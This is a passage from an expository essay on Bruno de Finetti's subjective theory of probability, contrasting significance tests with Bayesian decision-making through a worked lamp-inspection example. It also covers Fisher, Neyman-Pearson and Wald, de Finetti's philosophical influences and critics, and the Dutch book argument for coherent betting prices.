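# Bruno de Finetti's subjective probability and the attempt to turn statistical inference into decision-making

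## What a statistical test does and what it leaves open

Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) was an Italian mathematician and statistician who held that a probability is a particular person's degree of belief in an event, given what that person knows. Most statisticians of his time took probability to be a fact about the world, such as how often a coin lands heads over many tosses. De Finetti thought the difference mattered in practice. He wanted statisticians to treat testing hypotheses, estimating unknown quantities and designing experiments as choices between actions. To choose, a person weighs what each outcome is worth to them by how probable they think it is, and acts on the result.

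De Finetti most wanted to displace the statistical test. A statistical hypothesis specifies the probability of each possible set of data, and a test is a rule for rejecting the hypothesis when the data fall in a range that the hypothesis makes improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) gives the example of a student who claims to know by taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares five cups, tossing a coin to decide the order in each, and the student gets all five right. Someone guessing would do that with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. This is below the customary limit of 5%, so the experimenter rejects the hypothesis that she was guessing.

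The test does not settle whether she can taste the difference. The 3% applies only to students who are guessing. Among all students who would pass, the share with a real ability depends on how common that ability is.

### A batch of lamps

The same gap appears in a standard example from industry, where money is at stake. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, described a manufacturer who must either market a batch of lamps or withhold it. The manufacturer regards a batch with 4% defective lamps as good and a batch with 10% as bad. Real batches could have any percentage, but using two values simplifies the calculations. He tests a random sample of 25 lamps and follows a decision rule, which is a plan that assigns an action to each possible set of data. His rule is to market the batch if fewer than 3 lamps fail and otherwise withhold it.

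Suppose that the batch is good, and large enough that removing 25 lamps hardly changes its make-up. Each lamp then works with probability 0.96, so the probability of no failures is 0.96²⁵ = 0.3604. One failure can occur at any of 25 places, which gives 25 × 0.04 × 0.96²⁴ = 0.3754. Two failures can occur at 300 pairs of places, which gives 300 × 0.04² × 0.96²³ = 0.1877. Under this rule, the maker therefore markets a good batch with probability 0.9235, the sum of these three figures, and wrongly withholds it with probability 0.0765. The same steps with a failure probability of 0.10 instead of 0.04 show that he wrongly markets a bad batch with probability 0.5371.

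| Lamps that fail, of 25 | Probability if the batch is good | Probability if the batch is bad | Bad divided by good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3604 | 0.0718 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.3754 | 0.1994 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.1877 | 0.2659 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.0600 | 0.2265 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.0137 | 0.1384 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0646 | 27 |

Statisticians call the two probabilities of going wrong the error rates of the test. Alpha is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, which here means withholding a good batch, and it equals 0.0765, or about 1 in 13. Beta is the probability of failing to reject the hypothesis when the stated alternative is true, which here means marketing a bad batch, and it equals 0.537. So the rule does fairly well with good batches but poorly with bad ones, more than half of which reach the shops. The maker can reduce one error rate by accepting a higher value of the other. If he markets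 only when fewer than 2 lamps fail, beta falls to 0.27 and alpha rises to 0.26. To lower both, he has to test more lamps.

The probability that this batch is bad is a different quantity from either error rate, because it also depends on how common bad batches are. Suppose 100 of a thousand batches are bad. Under the original rule the maker withholds about 69 of the 900 good batches and 46 of the 100 bad ones, so 60% of the batches he withholds are good. If 500 of the thousand are bad, he withholds about 38 good batches and 231 bad ones under the same rule with the same error rates, and only 14% of the batches he withholds are good.

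De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, made the point with a deliberately absurd case, in which every object on a production line is defective and the rule is to accept every hundredth one. The rule leads to a wrong decision only 1% of the time, but every acceptance is wrong. He did not suppose that any statistician believed otherwise, but he suspected that most people would find the guarantee less comforting once somebody spelled this out to them.

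The error rates also do not include the cost of a mistake. A maker who pays when customers return faulty lamps and a maker who sells cheap lamps to people who never complain would compute the same 0.0765 and 0.537, but the two have no reason to act alike.

### From the data to a probability, and from there to a loss

Three further pieces of arithmetic fill the gap, and de Finetti's program uses all of them.

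The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Three failures have probability 0.2265 in a bad batch and 0.0600 in a good one, so the ratio is 0.2265 / 0.0600 = 3.8. The ratio contains information that the test result does not. The maker withholds the batch after either three or five failures, though the ratio is 3.8 for three and 27 for five. He markets it after two failures, even though two failures are somewhat more probable if the batch is bad.

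Bayes' theorem turns a likelihood ratio into a probability, on condition that the maker had a probability to start with. His prior probability is the one he holds before taking the data into account, and his posterior probability is the one he holds afterwards. The theorem runs:

posterior probability of bad = (prior of bad × probability of the data if bad) / (prior of bad × probability of the data if bad + prior of good × probability of the data if good).

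If the maker, from what he knows of his factory, gives a probability of 0.10 to the batch being bad, and three lamps fail, his posterior probability that the batch is bad is (0.10 × 0.2265) / (0.10 × 0.2265 + 0.90 × 0.0600) = 0.30. It would be 0.79 if he had started at 0.50.

The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, after his death. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, points out that Bayes solved a special case and that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later gave the general statement. Reasoning backwards from data to hypotheses was called inverse probability, and it dominated statistical work until the early twentieth century. The algebra is beyond dispute, but there is disagreement over the 0.10 and over whether the maker can legitimately attach a probability to something that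 is already either true or false.

The decision also requires a loss, a number for how bad an outcome is for the person deciding. (Utility measures how good it is.) The expected loss of an action is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose marketing a bad batch costs the maker 10,000 dollars in returns and marketing a good one costs him nothing. If the probability that the batch is bad is 0.30, the expected loss of marketing it is 0.30 × 10,000 + 0.70 × 0 = 3,000 dollars. He can calculate the expected loss of withholding the batch in the same way and choose the action with the smaller expected loss.

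### Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, and Wald

By 1950 hardly any leading statistician recommended that the maker proceed like this. The people who developed the tests in use had set out to avoid prior probabilities, and they disagreed about what a test was for.

Ronald Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist, did the most to get working scientists to use statistical tests. His handbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) presented tests of significance as a way to examine whether data are "in harmony with" a suggested hypothesis. He declared that inverse probability "must be wholly rejected". He argued that a sample justifies assigning a probability to a hypothesis only in the trivial case where the population itself comes from a larger population of known make-up. To rank hypotheses in the light of data, he used a quantity he called likelihood, which he insisted is not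 a probability.

Fisher meant the 5% limit as a rough screen. In a 1926 passage quoted in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), he proposed to ignore results that miss the limit, and to treat a fact as established only when a well-designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach it. In the lamp example, a single failure can decide whether a result is significant. If the hypothesis under test is that the batch is good, three or more failures have probability 0.0765, which misses the limit, while four or more have probability 0.0165, which meets it. For Fisher, missing the limit would not have shown that the batch was good. He wrote in 1935, as quoted in *Milk, Tea, and Statistics*, that the hypothesis under test (the "null hypothesis") "is never proved or established, but is possibly disproved".

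Jerzy Neyman, a Polish mathematician, and Egon Pearson, who worked in London, admired Fisher's tests but thought they lacked a mathematical foundation that would justify choosing one test over another with the same alpha. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) introduced the alternative hypothesis and with it the second error rate, beta. Among all rules with a given alpha, the investigator should use the one with the smallest beta, which rejects the hypothesis when the likelihood ratio against it is large enough. The lamp maker's rule is of this kind because the ratio in the table rises with each extra failure.

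To get this result, Neyman and Pearson gave up any claim about the case in hand. No test, they wrote, can by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. It can supply "rules to govern our behaviour", and whoever follows them will not be wrong too often in the long run. They compared the problem of balancing the two errors to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals, and they concluded that in statistics too the balance "must be left to the investigator". Consequences thus entered the theory, but the mathematics did not handle them. Fisher's *Referee's report* (1932) for the Royal Society recommended the paper as a considerable advance, though he later quarrelled bitterly with Neyman over whether science has any use for such rules.

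Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University in New York, made the consequences of decisions part of the statistical problem. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) starts from the hypotheses that might be true, the decisions open to the experimenter, the loss from each decision under each hypothesis, and the cost of making observations. In one of his examples, a lot of manufactured goods is inspected and then accepted or rejected. The loss from accepting the lot is zero as long as the proportion of defectives stays below some break-even point, and beyond that point it grows in proportion to the excess. The loss from rejecting is zero above the break-even point and grows in proportion to the shortfall below it. Testing a hypothesis, estimating a quantity, and deciding how many observations to make and when to stop all became special cases of one problem, the choice of a decision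 rule.

Wald judged a rule by its risk, which is the expected loss under a given hypothesis plus the expected cost of the observations. The maker's 3,000 dollars was an average over good and bad batches, weighted by his posterior probability, with the data held fixed. Wald instead held the state of the batch fixed and averaged over the data that might have turned up. For the original lamp rule and a bad batch, leaving aside the cost of testing, the risk is 0.537 × 10,000 = 5,370 dollars. Calculating risk requires no prior probability, which was its attraction. But every rule has two risks, one for good batches and one for bad, and when one rule does better on good batches and another on bad ones, risk alone does not settle which to use.

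### De Finetti and the question he put

De Finetti came to statistics from outside the field. He was born in Innsbruck to Italian parents and took a degree in applied mathematics in Milan in 1927. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, report that he never attended a course in probability or statistics; a biologist's article on heredity drew him to the subject. He worked at the central statistical institute in Rome from 1927 to 1931, then moved to Trieste as an actuary for the insurer Assicurazioni Generali. Insurers price uncertain events, often with thin data, and Piccinini, di Poppa and Arden (2004), in *Guide to the Bruno de Finetti Papers, 1924-2000*, trace his idea of probability partly to this kind of work. He won a competition for a professorship in Trieste before the war, but a Fascist law barred unmarried men from the post,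 and he took it up only after the war. He moved to the University of Rome in 1954 and taught there until 1976.

De Finetti set out his theory in papers from 1931 and 1937. According to the HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought, he derived probability from a person's own judgements independently of Frank Ramsey, who had done something similar in Cambridge in 1926. In 1937 he heard Neyman lecture at a conference in Geneva, and the two disagreed in print about the role of Bayes' theorem. Few others took notice until the 1950s, when Leonard Savage, an American statistician who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, introduced de Finetti's writings to English-speaking readers. Savage taught de Finetti the methods of the opposing school, and de Finetti pressed Savage to go further with the subjective approach. De Finetti later said it was thanks to Savage that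 people no longer saw his work as a "blasphemous but harmless heresy". His two-volume treatise on probability came out in Italian in 1970 and in English in 1974 and 1975.

As far as Cifarelli and Regazzini know, de Finetti proved no new theorems about decisions. He interpreted the theory that Wald and others had built, and even counted one of Wald's theorems as an involuntary argument for his own side. His interpretation already appears in his 1951 paper, which he presented at a symposium in Berkeley in the summer of 1950. There he objected to the phrase "to accept" a hypothesis. He wrote that a person decides on an action, which is different from the hypothesis even when it is the action they would choose if they knew the hypothesis to be true. The lamp maker who puts a batch on the market may think it is probably bad, but sell it anyway because the lamps are cheap and his customers are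 forgiving.

Decisions based on personal probabilities are harder to use in place of tests when more than one person is involved. The maker alone can quickly calculate what to do from his starting probability of 0.10 and his 10,000 dollars, but a buyer who starts at 0.50 will reach 0.79 after the same three failures that bring the maker to 0.30. Although a test leaves out a lot, it at least gives both of them the same answer.

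## Why de Finetti made probability a matter of personal belief

The lamp maker and the buyer saw the same three failures and made no arithmetic errors, yet one ended at 0.30 and the other at 0.79. They had started from different priors, and de Finetti thought that a prior could not be mistaken. In *Probabilism*, an essay first published in Italian in 1931, he wrote that however a person evaluates the probability of an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong" (de Finetti, 1989).

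If the batch turns out to be bad, the maker's 0.30 is not false, because he never claimed that the batch was good. De Finetti separated prediction, a claim about what will happen, from prevision, his word for the value a person expects an uncertain quantity to have. For an event, the prevision is the probability. A dry day proves a prediction of rain wrong, but it does not make a probability of 0.7 false, because that number reports how strongly the person expected rain.

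In the preface to the English edition of his treatise, de Finetti wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", and he classed the belief in objective probability with the beliefs in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reprinted the preface with notes, beginning in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*. De Finetti meant that probabilities belong to people who are uncertain, not to coins or lamps. The uncertainty may concern the future, a badly recorded past, or a calculation that nobody has bothered to do. Someone who has not looked up the 2,001st decimal digit of π can give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10, although there is nothing random about π.

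Harold Jeffreys, an English geophysicist who also used Bayes' theorem, rejected this kind of example. He argued that mathematics already settles each digit, so the probability is 0 or 1 even if nobody knows which. De Finetti's answer describes people better, but he has to require coherence only with the logical consequences that a person has worked out. If coherence covered every logical consequence of what the person knows, Jeffreys would be right.

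### Hume, Vailati and the physicists

De Finetti traced his basic ideas to secondary school, where he came to prefer the British philosophers Locke, Berkeley and above all David Hume (last part of the preface, in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)*). Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that no reasoning can show that the future will resemble the past. People expect bread to nourish them out of habit, because it has done so before. De Finetti accepted this, and in 1931 he wrote that a scientist should ask why he himself expects a fact, rather than why it will come about. On this view, a law of nature is an expectation of which people are practically certain. This changes nothing for an engineer, who builds the same bridge whether he calls the law true or only relies on it.

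De Finetti treated causes the same way. When he denied that eclipses cause wars, he meant that seeing an eclipse would not make him expect a war any more than before. He admitted that he had no reason to prefer his own state of mind to a superstitious person's, except that it was the one he felt.

De Finetti thought Bayes' theorem supplied the numbers missing from Hume's account of habit, because it fixes how a person's expectations must change with evidence, given what they expected beforehand. In his review paper *Bayesianism*, de Finetti (1974) called induction nothing more than an application of this theorem and took Hume to be on his side, though he knew other scholars disagreed. The theorem does not solve Hume's problem, because it only carries forward expectations already in the prior. A person who sees no connection between past and future batches will learn nothing about future batches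 from a thousand past ones. De Finetti could explain one opinion by deriving it from simpler opinions, chiefly exchangeability, the judgement that the order of observations makes no difference to their probability. He regarded any request for further justification as meaningless.

He also drew on pragmatism, the view that the meaning of an idea lies in what it leads a person to expect and do. De Finetti knew it through Giovanni Vailati, who had brought the ideas of the Americans Charles Peirce and William James to Italy. Vailati wrote in 1909 that people do not see distances and shapes but "foresee" them, inferring them from visual signs. *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought* quotes this passage and traces de Finetti's theory of prevision to ideas like it. The evidence for this link is a resemblance, though de Finetti did name Vailati as a favourite.

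De Finetti took from physics the rule that a definition should specify how to measure the thing defined. Einstein had shown that calling two distant events simultaneous means nothing until somebody specifies a procedure for checking, with clocks and light signals. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach had earlier wanted to rid mechanics of quantities that nobody could observe, and the American physicist Percy Bridgman later made it a general doctrine that a concept means the operations by which people measure it. De Finetti wanted such an operation for probability, and he found it in observing how a person decides when something is at stake. He used bets, and later penalties for bad forecasts, to elicit the person's probabilities. In *Foresight*, published in French in 1937, he thought it obvious that bets reveal these probabilities, though he later grew less sure.

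De Finetti also had a political motive, which he announced at the end of the 1931 essay. He described fascism, relativism, futurism and even bolshevism as parts of one revolt against truths that supposedly hold whatever anybody thinks. He recalled marching in October 1922 as a "faithful Blackshirt", and guessed that his anger at the absolute principles of liberal politicians had done a great deal to form his ideas. His arguments about probability do not depend on any of this. In a preface he signed in 1973, he maintained that his view is compatible with any philosophical position.

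Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had independently reached much the same definition. He started from John Maynard Keynes's view that logic fixes how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Ramsey could find no such logical relation and used a person's actual degree of belief instead. According to *The subjective theory*, de Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928, perhaps a little later than Ramsey, but published first, in 1930. Ramsey died that year at 26 without hearing of de Finetti, and his own paper came out in 1931. Ramsey had allowed that physics and statistics might need a different sense of probability, but de Finetti accepted only the subjective one. De Finetti also tied the idea to exchangeability. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, argues that this closed the gap between belief and frequency, and that the subjective view could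 gain credibility with statisticians only after that.

### Equal cases and frequencies

The oldest definition of probability divides the number of favourable cases by the number of possible ones, so each ball in a lottery of 90 has probability 1/90. Many writers had complained that this definition is circular, because it works only if the cases are equally probable. De Finetti was more interested in what people mean when they call the cases equal. The 90 balls carry different numbers and lie in different places, so people who call them equal mean that these differences are unknown or have no influence on the draw. But saying that a difference has no influence only means that learning about it would not change one's probability. The symmetry therefore counts because somebody has already made a judgement of probability.

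He was harsher about the logical view of Keynes and of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who sought rules that would fix the probability of a hypothesis from the evidence. In the middle part of the preface, which appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti called the logical view more superficial than the classical one because it relies on similarities between sentences. The wording can change the number of cases, since the same lamp has two if it is described as "working or dead" and three if it is described as "bright, dim or dead".

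Most of his opponents, however, defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of trials. But a frequency belongs to a class, and somebody has to choose the class. De Finetti's example was the death of Tizio, a forty-year-old Italian lawyer. Tizio is a person, an Italian, a lawyer, and a forty-year-old Italian lawyer, and each of these classes has its own death rate. The lamp maker has the same problem. One batch in ten from his factory may be bad, but the figure could be one in four for batches made on a Monday, or one in thirty for those with the new filament. His records contain all three figures but no rule for choosing which to use for the batch on his bench.

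A frequentist can answer, as Richard von Mises did in the best-known form of the frequency theory, that probability does not apply to a single batch. De Finetti considered that position a surrender, because people mostly want probabilities for single events. An insurer asks whether this vessel will sink on its next voyage, and a doctor asks what will happen to this patient under this treatment. Frequencies still help as evidence. A maker who has seen a hundred bad batches in a thousand, and sees nothing special about the next, will sensibly give it a 0.10 probability of being bad. In 1974 de Finetti remarked that the frequency definition survived because it was the worst possible one. Frequency and probability have so many real connections that people keep confusing them.

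Repeating the experiment does not solve this problem. Suppose a coin lands heads about 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and somebody concludes that experience has confirmed a probability of 1/2. The evaluation they claim to have confirmed gives the same probability to each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of heads and tails. One of those sequences had to occur, and de Finetti asked how its occurrence could show that all of them had been equally probable. The frequency supports 1/2 only for somebody who has already decided to let frequencies guide their probabilities.

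De Finetti also refused to speak of an "unknown probability". The percentage of defective lamps in a batch may be unknown, but it is a fact that the maker could find by testing every lamp. If someone says that a coin has an unknown probability of heads, which could be 0.5 or 0.6, no observation could settle a bet on which value is right. In de Finetti's view, "the probability is 0.5" expresses an opinion, so it cannot be a hypothesis with a probability of its own. Statisticians use such hypotheses constantly, and he set out to recover their results without them.

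### Treating the very improbable as impossible

Frequentists connected their theory to observation with a theorem and a rule. The theorem, the law of large numbers, states that in a long series of independent trials the frequency of an event will very probably lie close to its probability. The rule, that an event of tiny probability does not happen, let them replace "very probably" with "will". Philosophers call this rule Cournot's principle, after the French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot.

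Yet very improbable events happen all the time. Suppose the third, eighth and twentieth of the maker's 25 lamps fail and the others work. In a good batch, this exact pattern has probability 0.04³ × 0.96²², or about 1 in 38,000. In a bad batch, the probability is 0.10³ × 0.90²², or about 1 in 10,000. If improbable events do not happen, the maker can reject both hypotheses, although he is sure one of them is true.

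The usual defence is to apply the principle only to a few remarkable events chosen in advance, such as a frequency far from its expected value. De Finetti agreed that everybody expects these events not to occur. But he asked who is practically certain of this, and what such certainty is if not a very high degree of belief. Giving an event a probability close to 1 already means almost fully expecting it, so adding that it will almost surely occur repeats the opinion without connecting it to anything outside that opinion.

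The mathematicians Guido Castelnuovo and Maurice Fréchet held that probability theory, like every science, fits the facts only roughly. De Finetti replied by contrasting probability theory with Galileo's law of falling bodies. The law gives a definite distance for a definite time, and when a bullet misses the mark, one can attribute the miss to the air. The probability calculus allows even a run of 1,000 heads, though it makes one extremely improbable. He added that if nothing very improbable ever happened, that would count against the calculus.

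De Finetti was right that the principle adds something the mathematics does not contain. A follower of Neyman could agree and keep using the tests, because Neyman and Pearson offered them as rules of behaviour, not as proof that a rejected hypothesis is false. People treat coin tosses as independent, with a probability of 1/2 each, until heads come up far too often, and then they drop the assumption. Strictly, this is a contradiction, since anyone who would drop the assumption after many heads never thought the tosses independent. But de Finetti saw that the habit works because the small changes of opinion people ignore along the way hardly matter and are seldom worth working out.

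### Whether leaving out opinion makes a conclusion more objective

Much of the resistance to de Finetti came from people who agreed that prior probabilities are opinions and therefore wanted to keep them out of science. He replied in 1974 that opinions get in anyway. The lamp maker who tests only for 4% and 10% defective has decided that other percentages do not matter. If he refuses to state a prior, he makes the same judgement more crudely, by treating every other percentage as impossible. A method that seems to do without a prior may also give the same answers as some particular prior would. A statistician who uses it to avoid the responsibility of choosing a prior has then adopted the opinion of a "Mr Somebody" who may not exist.

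De Finetti thought some opinions were more stable than others. He was willing to call a probability "more or less subjective", though never "more or less objective". A person may give white a probability of 1/2 both for an urn known to hold half white balls and for an urn of unknown composition. If ten draws in a row are white, with the ball put back each time, the person will move well away from 1/2 for the unknown urn but stay at 1/2 for the other. De Finetti compared people who wanted to build on facts alone to a builder who finds sand on the site, removes it and builds on the void.

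De Finetti thought science could achieve agreement that grows with evidence. Suppose the maker and the buyer both see two samples of 25 lamps, with five failures in each. The likelihood ratio is about 27 for each sample and about 720 for the two together. The maker's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.988 and the buyer's from 0.50 to 0.999. Their initial disagreement has almost disappeared, though neither has found a true probability. This convergence depends on the starting opinions. A probability that starts at exactly zero never changes, and one that starts close enough to zero may need more lamps than are available to raise it much.

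### Behaviour, and odd opinions

James Joyce, Donald Gillies and other philosophers read de Finetti as a behaviourist who defined a belief by the bets a person would accept. This definition would leave out any aspect of belief that does not show in betting, and a cautious person who refuses to gamble would seem to have no beliefs.

Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that de Finetti was describing how to measure an expectation that the person already has. De Finetti worried that people value money unevenly, and that someone facing a clever bookmaker has reasons to misstate their probabilities. Neither worry would make sense if a probability simply were whatever the bet yields. When he later replaced bets with penalties, he did not think he had changed the meaning of probability, just as replacing a mercury thermometer does not change what temperature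 is. Berkovitz's reading seems right, although de Finetti's wording gave his critics reason to object. He called his basis "normative-behaviouristic" in the preface, and wrote in the treatise that the value the measurement reveals is "by definition" a person's prevision.

Berkovitz calls de Finetti an instrumentalist, for whom probabilities are tools for managing uncertainty. Instrumentalism also covers the view that probability is a useful fiction, which fits him less well. David Spiegelhalter, a British statistician, ended a 2024 essay in *Nature* by suggesting that probability probably does not exist but that it is useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, objects that de Finetti saw probability as the logic a person's beliefs must follow to be coherent, not as a convenient fiction. Costa is right about degrees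 of belief, which are real. But de Finetti did regard the unknown probability as a fiction, and in 1974 he allowed statisticians to reason as if it existed so long as they remembered that it did not.

A more damaging complaint is that he let people believe almost anything. The philosopher Alan Hájek called the result a permissive epistemology, "licensing doxastic states that we would normally call crazy" (doxastic states are states of belief), and Henry Kyburg and Stathis Psillos made similar criticisms. De Finetti himself gave an example in 1931. A numerologist is convinced that 7 and 39 will come up in a lottery draw and gives them probabilities of 9/10 and 8/10. The 7 then fails to appear with probability 1/10 and the 39 with probability 2/10, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 3/10. Coherence therefore requires him to give the pair a probability of at least 7/10. De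 Finetti had no further objection to a numerologist who did so. He thought the man crazy, and he would also have shuddered at anyone who called castor oil the most delicious drink in the world, but he could not see what it would mean to say that either was wrong.

Berkovitz answers that de Finetti asked for much more than coherence. De Finetti warned people not to assume that a subjective choice takes no effort, and not to leave the choice to a standard procedure. He told them to think about every aspect of the problem, compare it with others, and look for the reasons behind other people's evaluations. The statistician Philip Dawid adds that de Finetti did rank appraisers as better or worse. The penalties de Finetti used to draw out a person's probabilities also give a score once the outcomes are known, and a numerologist who gives a probability of 9/10 every week will score very badly.

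These replies show that de Finetti did not recommend odd opinions, but they give him no reason to call a careful, coherent numerologist wrong before the draw. The forecast can be scored only afterwards, and anyone who uses last year's score to criticise next week's forecast is judging that next week will be like last year, which the numerologist may coherently deny. Berkovitz himself reports that coherence was the only requirement de Finetti thought universal, so Hájek has described the rules correctly. Whether that is a fault depends on whether anyone can state a stricter rule. The obvious candidates are to give equal cases equal probability and to match probabilities to frequencies, but a person has to make a judgement of probability before applying either.

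### The chances that physicists measure

Radium is a harder case for de Finetti's view than the lottery. He noted in 1931 that some atoms in a piece of radium will decay in the next minute and others only after thousands of centuries, though physicists could find no difference between them beforehand. Yet physicists everywhere agree on the half-life, the time in which half of the atoms decay, so it looks like a property of radium, just as density is.

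De Finetti could account for part of this. It made no difference to him whether an atom's decay was already determined, since the physicist is uncertain either way. Physicists agree because they share evidence, and people who start with moderate opinions and see billions of decays will end up with nearly the same probability. In lectures late in his life, which Berkovitz quotes, he accepted that probabilistic laws in physics are rules for arriving at reasonable probabilities. He added that no result could refute such a theory, since it rules out none of the possible results, though scientists may have good reason to replace an unsuccessful theory with a more promising one.

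This explains why physicists agree with each other, but not why the frequencies they observed were so steady. In 1931 de Finetti wrote that it makes almost no sense to ask for an objective reason. He compared saying that events conform to a real probability to the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The comparison works well against a coin's "tendency" to land heads, which people know only from the tosses. It works less well against radium, because quantum theory connects the half-life to the energy of the emitted particles, which physicists can measure separately. De Finetti could still call the theory a rule for forming expectations, but he would then have to explain why it does so much better than a rule that gives radium a half-life of ten years.

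## Measuring a belief with bets and penalties

The lamp maker began with a probability of 0.10 that his batch was bad, but he could as easily have announced 0.05 or 0.20. Asking how strongly he feels would not settle the number. Ramsey considered measuring belief by strength of feeling but rejected the idea, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. Like de Finetti, he measured beliefs by bets instead.

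### The price of a ticket

A ticket pays 1 dollar if a certain event happens and nothing if it does not. A person names a price for the ticket. An opponent then decides whether the person must buy or sell at that price, and how many tickets, up to a modest limit. The price is the person's probability for the event. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, worked in lire and called this number a betting ratio. Someone who sets the ratio at 0.30 will pay 30 lire for a promise of 100 lire if the event happens, and will just as readily accept 30 lire to make that promise.

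The price would mean little if the person knew in advance which side of the bet he would be on. Donald Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, compares him to a dealer in shares. A dealer will quote a low price if he knows a customer wants to sell, and a high one if he knows the customer wants to buy. If he cannot tell, he has to quote what he thinks the shares are worth.

Suppose someone prices a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow at $0.70, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't at $0.50. The opponent sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he loses $0.20 whether it rains or not. If he had priced them at $0.40 and $0.30, the opponent would have bought both for $0.70 and collected $1. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and de Finetti called prices incoherent if they allow one.

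To prove this in general, call the two prices p and q, both between 0 and 1. Buying both tickets brings the person 1 − (p + q), and selling both brings him (p + q) − 1. One of these is negative unless p + q = 1, so if the prices add up to anything else, the opponent can win for certain.

A total of 1 also protects him from a certain loss. Suppose the opponent makes him buy *a* tickets on rain and *b* tickets on no rain, where a negative number means that he sells. If it rains, he gains a(1 − p) − bq, which equals q(a − b) because 1 − p = q. If it stays dry, he gains b(1 − q) − ap, which equals −p(a − b). These amounts have opposite signs or are zero, so no choice of *a* and *b* makes him lose both ways.

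De Finetti's example was a match that can end in a win, a draw or a defeat, with prices of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. An opponent who buys a 100-lire ticket on each result pays 90 lire and is certain to receive 100. The three prices must therefore add up to 1. The prices of "defeat" and "no defeat" must also add up to 1, so the price of "no defeat" must equal the price of a win plus the price of a draw. This is the addition rule of probability. Other theories assume it or get it by counting cases, but de Finetti derived it from a person's wish to avoid a certain loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* still follows his setup for the bets.

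A person's prices can be incoherent even if they never bet. Hardly anyone meets an opponent who would exploit such prices, and a person who refuses every bet cannot lose one. But a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't are together worth exactly $1, so someone who prices them at $0.70 and $0.50 is willing to pay $1.20 for a dollar because it is split between two tickets. De Finetti approvingly quoted the British statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that the incoherent person is "a perpetual money-making machine".

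A critic can object that someone willing to buy each ticket alone may not be willing to buy both, since he may offer less for the second once he holds the first. This objection is reasonable when the sums are large, but weak for a dollar. A better objection is that people need not have a single price for both buying and selling. Gillies notes that real share dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling. If the maker would buy a ticket on "bad" for up to 0.25 and sell one for no less than 0.35, nobody can guarantee him a loss on it, yet he has not named a probability.

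De Finetti conceded in 1931 that exact degrees of belief are a fiction. He thought the fiction did no harm, because anyone who applies mathematics treats measured quantities as exact, and the result is only as precise as the inputs. This is a good defence of using a single number for a belief. But his concession also means that the fear of a sure loss does not by itself force anyone to have an exact degree of belief.

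Bets also work only if someone can settle them. Gillies points out that they therefore cannot measure someone's belief in a universal scientific law. A ticket that pays if every piece of copper conducts electricity will never pay, because nobody will ever have examined every piece.

### Bets that both sides call off

The maker also needs a price for "the batch is bad" given that exactly three lamps fail. De Finetti used a bet that both sides call off, with the money returned, if the condition is not met. Ramsey remarked that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century.

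The maker's other prices determine what this one must be. Before the test, he gives a probability of 0.10 × 0.2265 = 0.02265 to the batch being bad and three lamps failing. He gives 0.02265 + 0.90 × 0.0600 = 0.07665 to three lamps failing at all. Suppose he nevertheless prices the conditional ticket at 0.50. If a full ticket pays 1,000 dollars, the opponent can make three trades with him:

- The opponent buys a ticket on "bad and three failures" from him for 22.65 dollars.
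- The opponent sells him the conditional ticket for 500 dollars.
- The opponent sells him half a ticket on "three failures" for 38.33 dollars.

Unless exactly three lamps fail, the maker gets his 500 dollars back. He has received 22.65 and spent 38.33, so he has lost 15.68. If three lamps fail and the batch is good, he loses the 500 dollars but his half ticket pays 500, so his loss is the same. If three lamps fail and the batch is bad, he collects 1,000 from the conditional ticket and 500 from the half ticket but must pay out 1,000 on the ticket he sold, so he again loses 15.68.

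The sure loss disappears only if the conditional price is 0.02265 / 0.07665, or 0.30, the posterior probability that Bayes' theorem gave. The argument covers only the prices the maker quotes before the test, so it does not prove that he must still hold 0.30 after watching three lamps fail.

### A penalty with no opponent

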